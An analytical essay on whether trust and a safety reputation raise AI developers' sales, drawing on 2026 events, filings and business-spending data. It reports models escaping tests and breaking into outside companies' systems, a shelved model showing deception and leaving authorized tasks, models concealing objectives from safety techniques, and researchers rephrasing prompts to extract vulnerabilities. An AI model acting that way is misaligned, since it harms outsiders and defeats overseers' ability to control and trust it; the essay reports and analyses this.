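Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic's API revenue is about 1.8 times OpenAI's. Suppose that, based on the quality and price of each company's models, we would expect it to be only 1.4 times as large. Anthropic's revenue would then be roughly a quarter higher than expected. Trust could explain the difference, but so could fashion, habit, a better sales team or some aspect of quality that the tests missed. A single comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI cannot separate these explanations, because Anthropic could have all of these advantages at once.

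Databricks, a data company, publishes some of the data needed for such a calculation. It tracks how thousands of businesses divide their AI spending among developers, and measures how often each model completes real programming tasks and at what cost. But the tests use Databricks' own code and cover only programming, where trust probably matters least.

A more useful study would compare several kinds of work. If customers pay for trust, Anthropic's unexplained advantage should be larger for legal advice or insurance letters, where mistakes can stay hidden for months, than for code that a programmer can test in minutes. A general advantage, such as a better sales team, would raise spending on all kinds of work about equally, so it would not explain a difference between them. Researchers would still need good measures of quality for each task, since Claude might just be better at writing letters.

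A developer could also show a random half of its prospective customers an independent assessment of how well it protects its models from theft, then compare what the two groups buy. Those protections don't improve the letters or software that customers produce with the models, so any difference in sales would come from demand for safety from catastrophes or from a general impression that the developer is careful. No developer appears to have published such an experiment. The closest substitute is an event that changes a developer's reputation within days while its models stay the same.

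## What happened when AI developers' reputations changed suddenly

On Friday, February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. Many people's opinions of both companies changed that weekend even though the companies' models did not, making it the closest thing so far to an experiment on how much a good reputation helps an AI developer. Other events in 2026 tested how much bad news hurts one: Claude had frequent outages, several developers' models broke into outside computer systems, and a group of states sued OpenAI. Business customers mostly kept buying throughout all these events.

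### The refusal and the rush to Claude

Until shortly before its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was the only leading developer whose models the military had approved for classified systems. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) explains that defense contractors then had to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that the Pentagon accepted similar limits in its deal with OpenAI.

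Many app users sided with Anthropic. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On Saturday, February 28, Americans deleted ChatGPT about four times as often as on the day before. American downloads of Claude rose 37 percent on Friday and 51 percent on Saturday, so they doubled in two days. On Monday, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Some of the new users paid, since Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 60 percent over that Friday and Saturday.

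ChatGPT had only 2 percent fewer daily American users than a week earlier, and its daily users worldwide rose on the Monday. Its mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so Claude could have doubled its own by winning fewer than 2 percent of ChatGPT's users. An event can therefore greatly change a small developer's app business while having little effect on a larger rival's.

The dispute doesn't explain all of Claude's rise. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's American app store on January 28 and, based on Lee's figures, seems to have climbed roughly 100 places by February 22, five days before Trump's order. Downloads of Google's Gemini also grew unusually fast that weekend, although Google had no part in the dispute. Some people probably switched more because they wanted to leave ChatGPT than because they preferred Anthropic.

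Sensor Tower's figures end on March 3, when Claude had been the most downloaded app for four days. It isn't clear how many of the new users stayed. In Morning Consult's May survey of American adults, Claude still had a below-average reputation score, so the admiration had either faded by then or never spread far beyond the people who downloaded the app.

### Businesses were already moving

Anthropic also gained business customers. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) found that the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose from 24.4 percent in February to 30.6 percent in March, its largest monthly gain until then. Kharazian concluded that businesses had disregarded the government's threat.

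The table lists the year's main events beside the monthly change in each company's share of Ramp's businesses, in percentage points. It omits May because Ramp appears to have changed its method.

| 2026 | Event | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Refusal, in the last days of the month | +4.9 | Little change |
| March | Designation and lawsuit | +6.3 | Little change |
| April | Claude outages and usage limits | +3.8 | −2.9 |
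| June | Anthropic withdraws two models | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| July | Both companies disclose break-ins, late in the month | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| August | First full month after the disclosures | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| September | Appeals court upholds the designation | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| October | Intrusion at Anthropic; states sue OpenAI | +1.1 | 0.0 |

Almost all of February's gain came before the dispute reached its peak. If Anthropic had kept adding 4.9 points a month, it would have reached 34.2 percent in April. It reached 34.4 percent, growing faster than that pace in March and slower in April. By this measure, the dispute added almost nothing within two months. But growth might have slowed without the dispute, and goodwill from some customers might have offset the fear that the designation caused in others.

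Ramp's customers may also have had unusually little to fear from the Pentagon. Anthropic did best among companies with venture capital funding, 66 percent of which paid it in March, and a young software company is less likely than an aircraft manufacturer to depend on the Pentagon. But Okta, whose software handles employees' logins, found a similar trend in data from more than 20,000 organizations. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business accounts in March and in monthly users in April.

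Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* reports that several Fortune 500 companies were not changing their contracts. An engineering executive at Google, one of Anthropic's partners, had no plans to change anything either. This is weak evidence of trust, because leaving would have been hard. A consultant told Axios that companies hadn't expected Claude to become so difficult to remove. Kharazian, by contrast, thought switching from Claude to OpenAI's Codex was very easy. Both can be right, since a programmer can change coding tools in a day, while an insurer that has built Claude into its claims software would have to test everything again.

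### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's executives described the damage in court filings in March, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarizes. They named these losses:

| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year |
| A partner's switch to a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million in expected sales |
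| Disrupted talks with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| A paused contract | $15 million |
| A contract that a financial technology company cut in half | $5 million |

These add up to about $450 million, although the total mixes yearly and one-time amounts and some of the disrupted talks may have resumed. To replace it with app subscriptions, Anthropic would have needed almost 1.9 million new customers paying $20 a month for a year.

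The company's finance chief warned of a much larger loss, "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, if customers read the designation broadly. The designation applied only to Pentagon work, but a cautious bank might stop using Claude altogether. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that the company's lawyer used these inquiries to argue for an urgent ruling. Anthropic had good reason to stress the harm in court, and customers who expressed doubts may not leave.

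Most customers apparently did not interpret the designation so broadly. Hammond (2026) reports in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Anthropic's annualized revenue (a month's sales multiplied by 12) grew from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. The losses in the table are about 0.7 percent of the July figure. No one can know whether sales would have grown faster without the dispute.

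The damage to government sales has lasted longer than the rush of downloads. Anthropic's annualized public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and the company expected billions of dollars from the sector over five years. By June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other developers' models, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). Anthropic was also already short of computing power when its reputation improved, and a company in that position earns less from extra demand.

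Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that it had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the government (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, but Lin's ruling remained in effect (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

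Limits that reassure the public about an AI developer can worry military customers, who need to know that the software will work on command. The appeals court's majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge objected that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that the ruling increases uncertainty for other contractors. Some may decide that it is safer not to set limits.

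### Safety or a stand against the government?

Anthropic presented the refusal as a matter of safety. Its complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, says the government was retaliating against the company for its principle that the most capable AI systems should also be the safest. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* quotes Dario Amodei's argument that today's models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, agreed that such models make too many mistakes to control weapons. But she also gave Anthropic half the blame for the military's interest in them, saying the company had exaggerated what they could do.

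Many people who left ChatGPT seem to have had other reasons. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and some of OpenAI's critics pointed to its president's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political group. OpenAI had obtained similar limits on military use, so anyone who compared only the terms had little reason to change apps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", a criticism of OpenAI's conduct rather than its models.

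A better argument that the public was rewarding something related to safety is that Anthropic gave up valuable contracts to keep its published limits, which made its other promises more believable. A developer that will lose $150 million a year over a principle may also be willing to delay a dangerous model. But Anthropic had loosened its promise about such delays that same month, and few of its new users seem to have minded. They were probably rewarding courage, or opposition to Trump, more than protection against catastrophes.

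### The models Anthropic withdrew

On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. Roytburg cites media reports that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had gotten Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing their questions. Anthropic called the problem minor and said that rival models would reveal the same vulnerabilities without any trick. In a letter, dozens of security executives called finding vulnerabilities a normal ability for a model built to write secure code. Anthropic's reputation for safety had not made the government much more patient with the company.

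Businesses kept buying from Anthropic, whose older models were still available. Its share of Ramp's customers rose 1.4 points in June, to 42.4 percent, while OpenAI's slipped slightly. But Hammond reports that revenue growth slowed that month, largely because of the order, and recovered after the government allowed Fable to return on July 1. Customers can't pay for a model that is offline, so the slowdown is weak evidence about trust. By late August, analysts and investors thought customers cared more about price and performance than about the risk of another ban.

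When Fable came back, some customers objected to it for a different reason. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reports that Anthropic faced criticism for telling users it would keep their data for 30 days. According to Hammond, the rules on keeping data came from the government, and Kharazian thought these rules and Fable's high price had hurt its sales. Developers can use such records to look for misuse, so a measure that might protect outsiders made the product less attractive to buyers. Safety measures evidently sell better when they don't conflict with customers' privacy, and in September Anthropic introduced a system that monitors for misuse automatically without retaining data, as Kovacs (2026) describes in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*.

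### Outages without an exodus

Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI in April, during a bad period for Claude, although outages should in theory damage a developer's reputation more reliably than other failures. Ramp wrote in its May letter that users had recently experienced frequent outages, usage limits and disappointing results.

The outages may have happened partly because demand for Claude had outgrown Anthropic's computing power. The company reset all users' limits in April and arranged to get more computing power from SpaceX. Buyers who see a service struggling to meet demand may blame its popularity rather than its owner's carelessness.

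Ramp's figures could also miss business that Anthropic lost because of outages. A company that keeps its Claude subscription but sends its urgent work to OpenAI still counts as Anthropic's customer. At least half of the two companies' combined customers pay both, so much of the lost business would be of this kind. Anthropic also gained less share in April than in March, though its share had been rising so fast that some slowdown was likely anyway.

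OpenAI recovered in the summer. Its annualized revenue grew by 35 percent between the start of July and late August, to more than $40 billion. People with knowledge of the business told Hammond that the growth came from its new GPT-5.6 model. Poor service at Anthropic might have made customers more willing to look elsewhere, but they seem to have switched their spending only once they had a good, cheaper alternative.

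### Break-ins during tests

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). The company searched the records of more than 141,000 test runs and announced on July 30 that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the earliest incident was in April. CNN and *The Indian Express* later reported similar incidents at Meta and Google.

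These incidents were more relevant to catastrophic safety than any of the year's other events, because a developer had lost control of its models and the victims were outsiders. If customers cared about that kind of failure, we would expect them to have reacted to these incidents.

There is little sign that they did. In August, Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses rose by 0.3 points and OpenAI's by 0.1, both smaller gains than in July. Ramp found that spending per employee fell 9.7 percent among the top 1 percent of businesses. Kharazian attributed this drop to summer holidays, price cuts at both companies and a shift to cheaper models. Competition is a simpler explanation for the price cuts than an attempt to win back nervous customers, though that is also possible. By October, total AI spending had reached a new high.

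The closest thing to an apparent penalty came in September, when Anthropic's share fell by about 0.1 percentage points while OpenAI's rose by 0.8. But OpenAI's models had also broken into another company, so fear of such incidents would give customers little reason to switch from Anthropic to OpenAI. The fall in Anthropic's share is also so small that a revision to Ramp's figures could erase it.

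One reason for the calm may be that customers had nowhere better to go. OpenAI and Anthropic reported break-ins within nine days of each other, so an insurer could not avoid the problem by switching between them. Airlines were in a similar position after the Boeing crashes because there was only one other large supplier. The insurer also had no losses of its own. Fable's 30-day data rule harmed no one, but it concerned customers' own records, and it appears to have cost Anthropic more sales than the break-ins did.

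Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn warn that a firm worries less about failures when a later success can restore its reputation. OpenAI's experience over the summer also fits this warning, since the company released GPT-5.6, the model behind its recovery, in the same month that it disclosed its break-in.

Such forgiveness makes reputation a much weaker safeguard. The earlier formula for the price premium applies only if buyers who discover carelessness never pay the premium again. If they take away only a tenth of it, the premium must be ten times as large to keep a seller careful. For carelessness that buyers discover once in five years, the required premium rises from 5 to 50. The break-ins may have been honest mistakes, which buyers are right to treat more gently than deliberate neglect, but they can rarely tell the difference from outside.

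In the earlier model of two developers, occasional incidents could ruin the careful one by resetting its customers' trust. If incidents do almost no damage to trust, the careful developer benefits because its customers' trust can keep growing. But it gains nothing when its careless rival has an accident, because the rival loses almost no trust either.

### Did honesty cost more than silence?

Anthropic found its incidents only because it looked for them. A developer that had never checked its old tests would have kept a clean record, at least for a while. If customers punish companies that report accidents and trust those that say nothing, a developer can protect its reputation by not checking.

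If publishing an incident costs a developer 1 percent of a year's sales and having someone else expose it costs 5 percent, staying silent costs less on average unless the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. For a single incident among 141,000 test records, the chance could easily be lower.

In this case, disclosure seems to have done the companies little harm. OpenAI's sales grew quickly after it reported its break-in. Anthropic's share of businesses kept rising slightly in August, a little faster than OpenAI's. OpenAI's earlier disclosure may have helped Anthropic, since reporters could describe Anthropic's incidents as part of a wider problem. SpaceXAI's share was about 4 percent in both July and September, so at least one large rival did not take customers from the two companies that had disclosed incidents in July.

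The evidence does not show that customers rewarded honesty either. If they had admired Anthropic's search through its records, its share might have grown faster than before. A developer that publishes such reports therefore needs some other reason to do so, such as better safety research, good relations with regulators, or avoiding a worse story later.

### An intrusion, lawsuits and two scandals

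Business buyers say data security is among their main concerns, so an intrusion into a supplier's systems should matter more to them than a break-in elsewhere. In October, *eSecurity Planet* reported that a security startup's AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations. That month, Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 1.1 points, its best result since July. However, the exposed data were not very sensitive, and a bank's decision to delay a contract would not yet show up in monthly payments.

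In the same month, eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, Tech Policy Press reported. OpenAI's share of businesses did not change, and by Kharazian's count, business spending on its models grew 2.1 percent in October, compared with 0.5 percent for Anthropic's. The lawsuits concern people who confide in a chatbot, so a company that uses OpenAI's models to sort invoices may not consider them relevant.

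Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, did much worse. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. *Futurism* reported that it announced its bankruptcy in October after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and in December the company announced that the winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million. Here the victims were customers, and the company had no large business clients to keep it going. The collapse still isn't clear evidence about reputation, because legal costs and competition can destroy a company even when its remaining users like the product.

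At the start of 2026 there was also an international outcry over Grok, which had produced sexualized images of real people at users' request. Businesses could easily have punished xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, because very few depended on it. Its share of Ramp's businesses grew slowly, from 1.5 percent in July 2025 to about 3.1 percent in June 2026. The scandal may have contributed to the slow growth, but the company also had less to offer programmers at the time. In July its share rose by almost one percentage point, which Ramp called its fastest growth in a year, and by the fall it was the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data, so any penalty lasted months at most. Kharazian also saw no evidence that businesses would abandon it over Elon Musk's ties to the Trump administration, so businesses seem less interested in politics than the people who deleted ChatGPT.

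The only detailed evidence from the year of customers delaying or cutting contracts is in Anthropic's court filings about the Pentagon. Those customers were reacting to a government threat against a company that had refused something on principle. No comparable evidence has appeared for the outages or the break-ins, perhaps partly because Anthropic had a legal reason to count its losses from the designation, while no developer wants to publish its losses from an accident.

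### Did one company's trouble spread?

After the Pentagon dispute, the public distinguished between the two leading developers. People deleted one company's app, clearly to punish it, and downloaded the other's. In such cases, a rival's troubles can help a careful company.

The break-ins are harder to interpret. Growth slowed at both OpenAI and Anthropic in August, and SpaceXAI's share hardly changed between July and September, as we would expect if customers had become warier of AI in general. But spending then recovered to a record, and the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by a percentage point in October. After Taiwanese air crashes and the toy recalls of 2007, buyers avoided the whole product category for weeks or months. There was no drop that clear in AI purchases, though the usual summer slowdown could be hiding a smaller one.

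A company's trouble can also spread to its rivals through government action. The order to restrict Fable was based on an ability that, according to Anthropic, other developers' models also had. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions of dollars. Linthicum also thought foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries, since an American model could become unavailable overnight. Those customers would have the same worry about every American developer, including the careful ones.

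## What company filings and safety commitments show

By the fall of 2026, Anthropic had lost government sales because of its caution but was still growing. It had more paying American business customers than OpenAI, and its quarterly revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier. But a good reputation makes AI safer only if the company stays careful after earning it. A trusted company can afford more safety work, but it can also do less without customers noticing, because they see its products and publicity but very little of its internal work.

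A share prospectus is useful evidence because investors can sue a company whose prospectus misleads them. Anthropic filed the first version of its prospectus on October 26, 2026. In November, the company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

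Several of these risks come from being careful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026) quotes other passages, in which the company says that it has lobbied for rules that could slow its own growth, that its political positions could provoke a backlash, and that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny than "less transparent competitors" face. Openness therefore seems to have hurt Anthropic with regulators, although customers barely reacted when it published its incidents.

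Anthropic also warns that any safety controversy could be "significantly damaging to our business", even if the company was not at fault. Sales held up after the year's break-ins, which suggests that this is too pessimistic. But companies list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one they leave out. For the same reason, we can't conclude much from the list's focus on the costs of safety rather than its benefits.

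A month earlier, Dario Amodei had made the positive case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that Anthropic had tried to show that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially". Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business. If that is right, Anthropic did not expect investors to see costly caution as a source of profit.

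Anthropic warns that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. That would make a reputation for safety harder to support, because a developer that can't tell how safe its models are can't give customers good evidence of their safety.

### What the revenue pays for

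The table shows Anthropic's 2026 results in billions of dollars. The figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figures are calculated from the half-year totals.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

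Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. The company blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power bought on expensive short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for a program that matches donations.

In the year to the end of September, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million. However, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, the company's contracts guaranteed it only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. It is offering lower prices to get more customers to sign long contracts, which suggests that trust alone may not keep them.

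Anthropic's own obligations are much firmer. By November, it had committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing. That is about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Because Anthropic needs to keep its customers to meet these commitments, they mainly push it to keep its models capable and cheap. The need to keep customers could also make a company careful, but customers leave over price and performance much more readily than over catastrophic risk.

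Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on research and other uses rather than on serving current customers. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. Together, these equal 74 percent of revenue, but Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing, so the $9.7 billion may include other research costs. Even if computing took only 48 percent of revenue, as Huxiu reported, Anthropic would still have spent more than twice as much on computing for research and other uses as on serving customers.

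It is harder to say how much of this research makes models safer. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but that phrase doesn't specify an amount of money. Some research also improves both safety and capability, since a model that follows instructions faithfully is safer and more useful. A growing company can spend more on safety while increasing its spending on capability even more. If a company spends a fifth of a $1 billion research budget on safety, and later a tenth of a $10 billion budget, its safety spending rises from $200 million to $1 billion, while its spending on other research rises from $800 million to $9 billion.

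The most worrying use of the money is to make AI improve itself. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to have its models do the research that produces the next models, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In November the company added that AI might "imminently" accelerate progress dramatically enough to trigger extra precautions under its safety policy. Revenue from customers who trust Anthropic to be careful thus helps pay for a process that Amodei wants the law to limit.

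Anthropic also told investors that it had put off training a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft. If this set all of Anthropic's revenue growth back by a month, then at the third quarter's growth rate it would earn about 12 percent less at any given time, or roughly $680 million a month. That is an upper limit, and the true cost was probably much lower, because older models and new customers also contribute to growth. Protection against theft is also in Anthropic's commercial interest, since a thief who copied Claude could sell it. A delay to prevent harm only to outsiders would be better evidence of care.

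### The promise to wait

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was its clearest promise to put safety before sales, because it committed the company to delay development that might be dangerous. In February 2026, Purnell reported in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* that the company would no longer delay such development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

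Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". NineTwoThree, an agency that relays the interview, summarizes the argument as being that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the rest of the industry sprints. This is reasonable up to a point, but a second dangerous model can still add to the danger from the first. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that safety makes money, because if customers rewarded caution well enough, Anthropic could have waited without falling behind.

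Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She also thought the original policy paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to current harms such as chatbot errors. The two objections to Anthropic's priorities are nearly opposite, but both imply that its reputation had been better than its conduct.

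Under the new rule, success could still lead to some added safety. A company with a large lead would have to keep its promise to wait, so a reputation that steadily increased the lead would strengthen the promise. But Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. The promise is also weakest when developers are closely matched, which is when each has the most reason to rush.

Customers did not visibly object to the change in Anthropic's policy. Its share of businesses on Ramp rose faster in March than in any earlier month. Admiration for the company's stand against the Pentagon may have hidden some disappointment, but few insurers are likely to have read the old policy or noticed the change.

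### Slowing down only together

During 2026 Anthropic increasingly argued that developers should slow down, provided they all did. In June it said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

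Amodei's September essay went further and called for developers to improve their models more slowly. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, however, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by defecting.

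This is evidence against a strong trust feedback. If buyers paid a careful developer enough to cover the cost of slowing down, it could slow down first and earn more than its rivals. Anthropic has better reason than anyone to believe that such buyers exist, and it has not relied on them. But it could also have a reason unrelated to money for not slowing down first. If rivals kept going at full speed, Anthropic might lose a great deal of influence and delay dangerous AI by only a few weeks.

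Some critics think the warnings are marketing. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that Anthropic uses existential risk to market itself and that slowing frontier AI development would protect the companies already leading it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. Agreeing was easy because it committed no one to a particular delay. But the marketing charge is hard to test because an honest company would give the same warnings.

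### What OpenAI shelved and whom it dismissed

OpenAI is less closely associated with caution, but it did make some costly decisions. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of its frontier development after its models broke into Hugging Face. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

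OpenAI gave up a product it had already built, which is more convincing than a promise. But concern about service reliability could have led to the same decision, because customers would have noticed some of the same faults. A bank, for example, doesn't want an assistant that lies about its work or opens files it was told to leave alone. OpenAI also had to wait only weeks for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. OpenAI's share of Ramp's business customers did not change in October, which suggests that buyers neither rewarded nor punished the decision.

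On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company said the researchers had committed a "breach of trust" by violating rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was part of the job.

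Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has to protect some secrets, and people who work on safety can break legitimate rules. But the dismissals may matter for safety even if OpenAI was right, because employees often know about carelessness before anyone else. The three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement. If other employees are now less willing to speak to an evaluator, carelessness is less likely to be detected. In the earlier formula, halving the probability of detection doubles the premium buyers must pay to keep a developer careful.

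A month before, Anthropic had handled public criticism from its own staff differently. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned about the dangers of what the company was building. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said Coxon was right, and Lansing notes that Amodei affirmed the warnings too. Lansing suspects that the company had little choice, because it had already admitted the same dangers in its draft prospectus. The cases also aren't directly comparable, since Coxon left voluntarily, while OpenAI accused its researchers of breaking rules.

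### How a reputation can outlast good conduct

News of a shelved model or a resignation shows a buyer a small and unrepresentative part of a developer's behavior. Companies choose much of what they publish. They announce new evaluation programs but rarely disclose tests they skipped or warnings that managers ignored.

Reputations also change slowly. Suppose a company cuts its safety work in half, and each year its reputation falls by a fifth of the remaining gap between what buyers believe and what the company does. After three years, it would still have about three-quarters of its old reputation. It could spend the savings on making its models more capable and win customers who mistake the better product for more evidence that the company is careful.

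When Anthropic delayed its first chatbot in 2022, people worried about AI risk admired it, but some of that community had turned against it by the time it went public. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Former employees and people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had struggled to keep its safety culture as its staff grew beyond 5,000.

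A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and still wanted companies to compete on safety. The critics' complaints also don't prove that Anthropic has become less careful. Many critics object to building such powerful AI at all, and Anthropic is now much closer to building it. A company can spend more on safety each year and still create more danger. The dispute does show that experts and customers can change their opinions in opposite directions, since Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses tripled in a year while some of the best-informed observers lost trust in the company.

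A company's ownership could keep it careful when its customers don't. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of its directors, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, so new shareholders can't easily force the company to cut safety spending. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust protects much, because the founders and employees can together overrule it and it looks to him more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. On this view, Anthropic's care depends mainly on what its founders want. Anthropic can at least afford caution more easily now that it has the proceeds of the share sale as well as the $131 billion it already had, so a month's delay threatens it much less than the delay of 2022 did.

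### Evaluators inside the companies

The obvious remedy is to let outsiders see more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

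OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR's inclusion came soon after a dispute over how an OpenAI researcher had talked to METR.

These arrangements address the weakest part of the argument that a reputation for safety gives developers an advantage. A much smaller premium from buyers is enough to keep a developer careful when inspectors can expose carelessness before a disaster does. An evaluator who can read internal messages and test unreleased models might learn years before any customer that a developer had skipped its safeguards. METR also works with both leading developers, so it could become the first outsider able to compare them.

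But a bank examiner has legal authority, while METR depends on access that the company could decide not to renew. An organization in that position may hesitate to publish its harshest findings, even if no one asks it to hold back. A six-person team also can't watch everything in a company of more than 5,000, and the models are becoming harder to test. Most important for the trust feedback, customers have to learn of the findings and act on them. A critical METR report won't hurt Anthropic's business if banks and insurers respond to it as they did to the break-ins.

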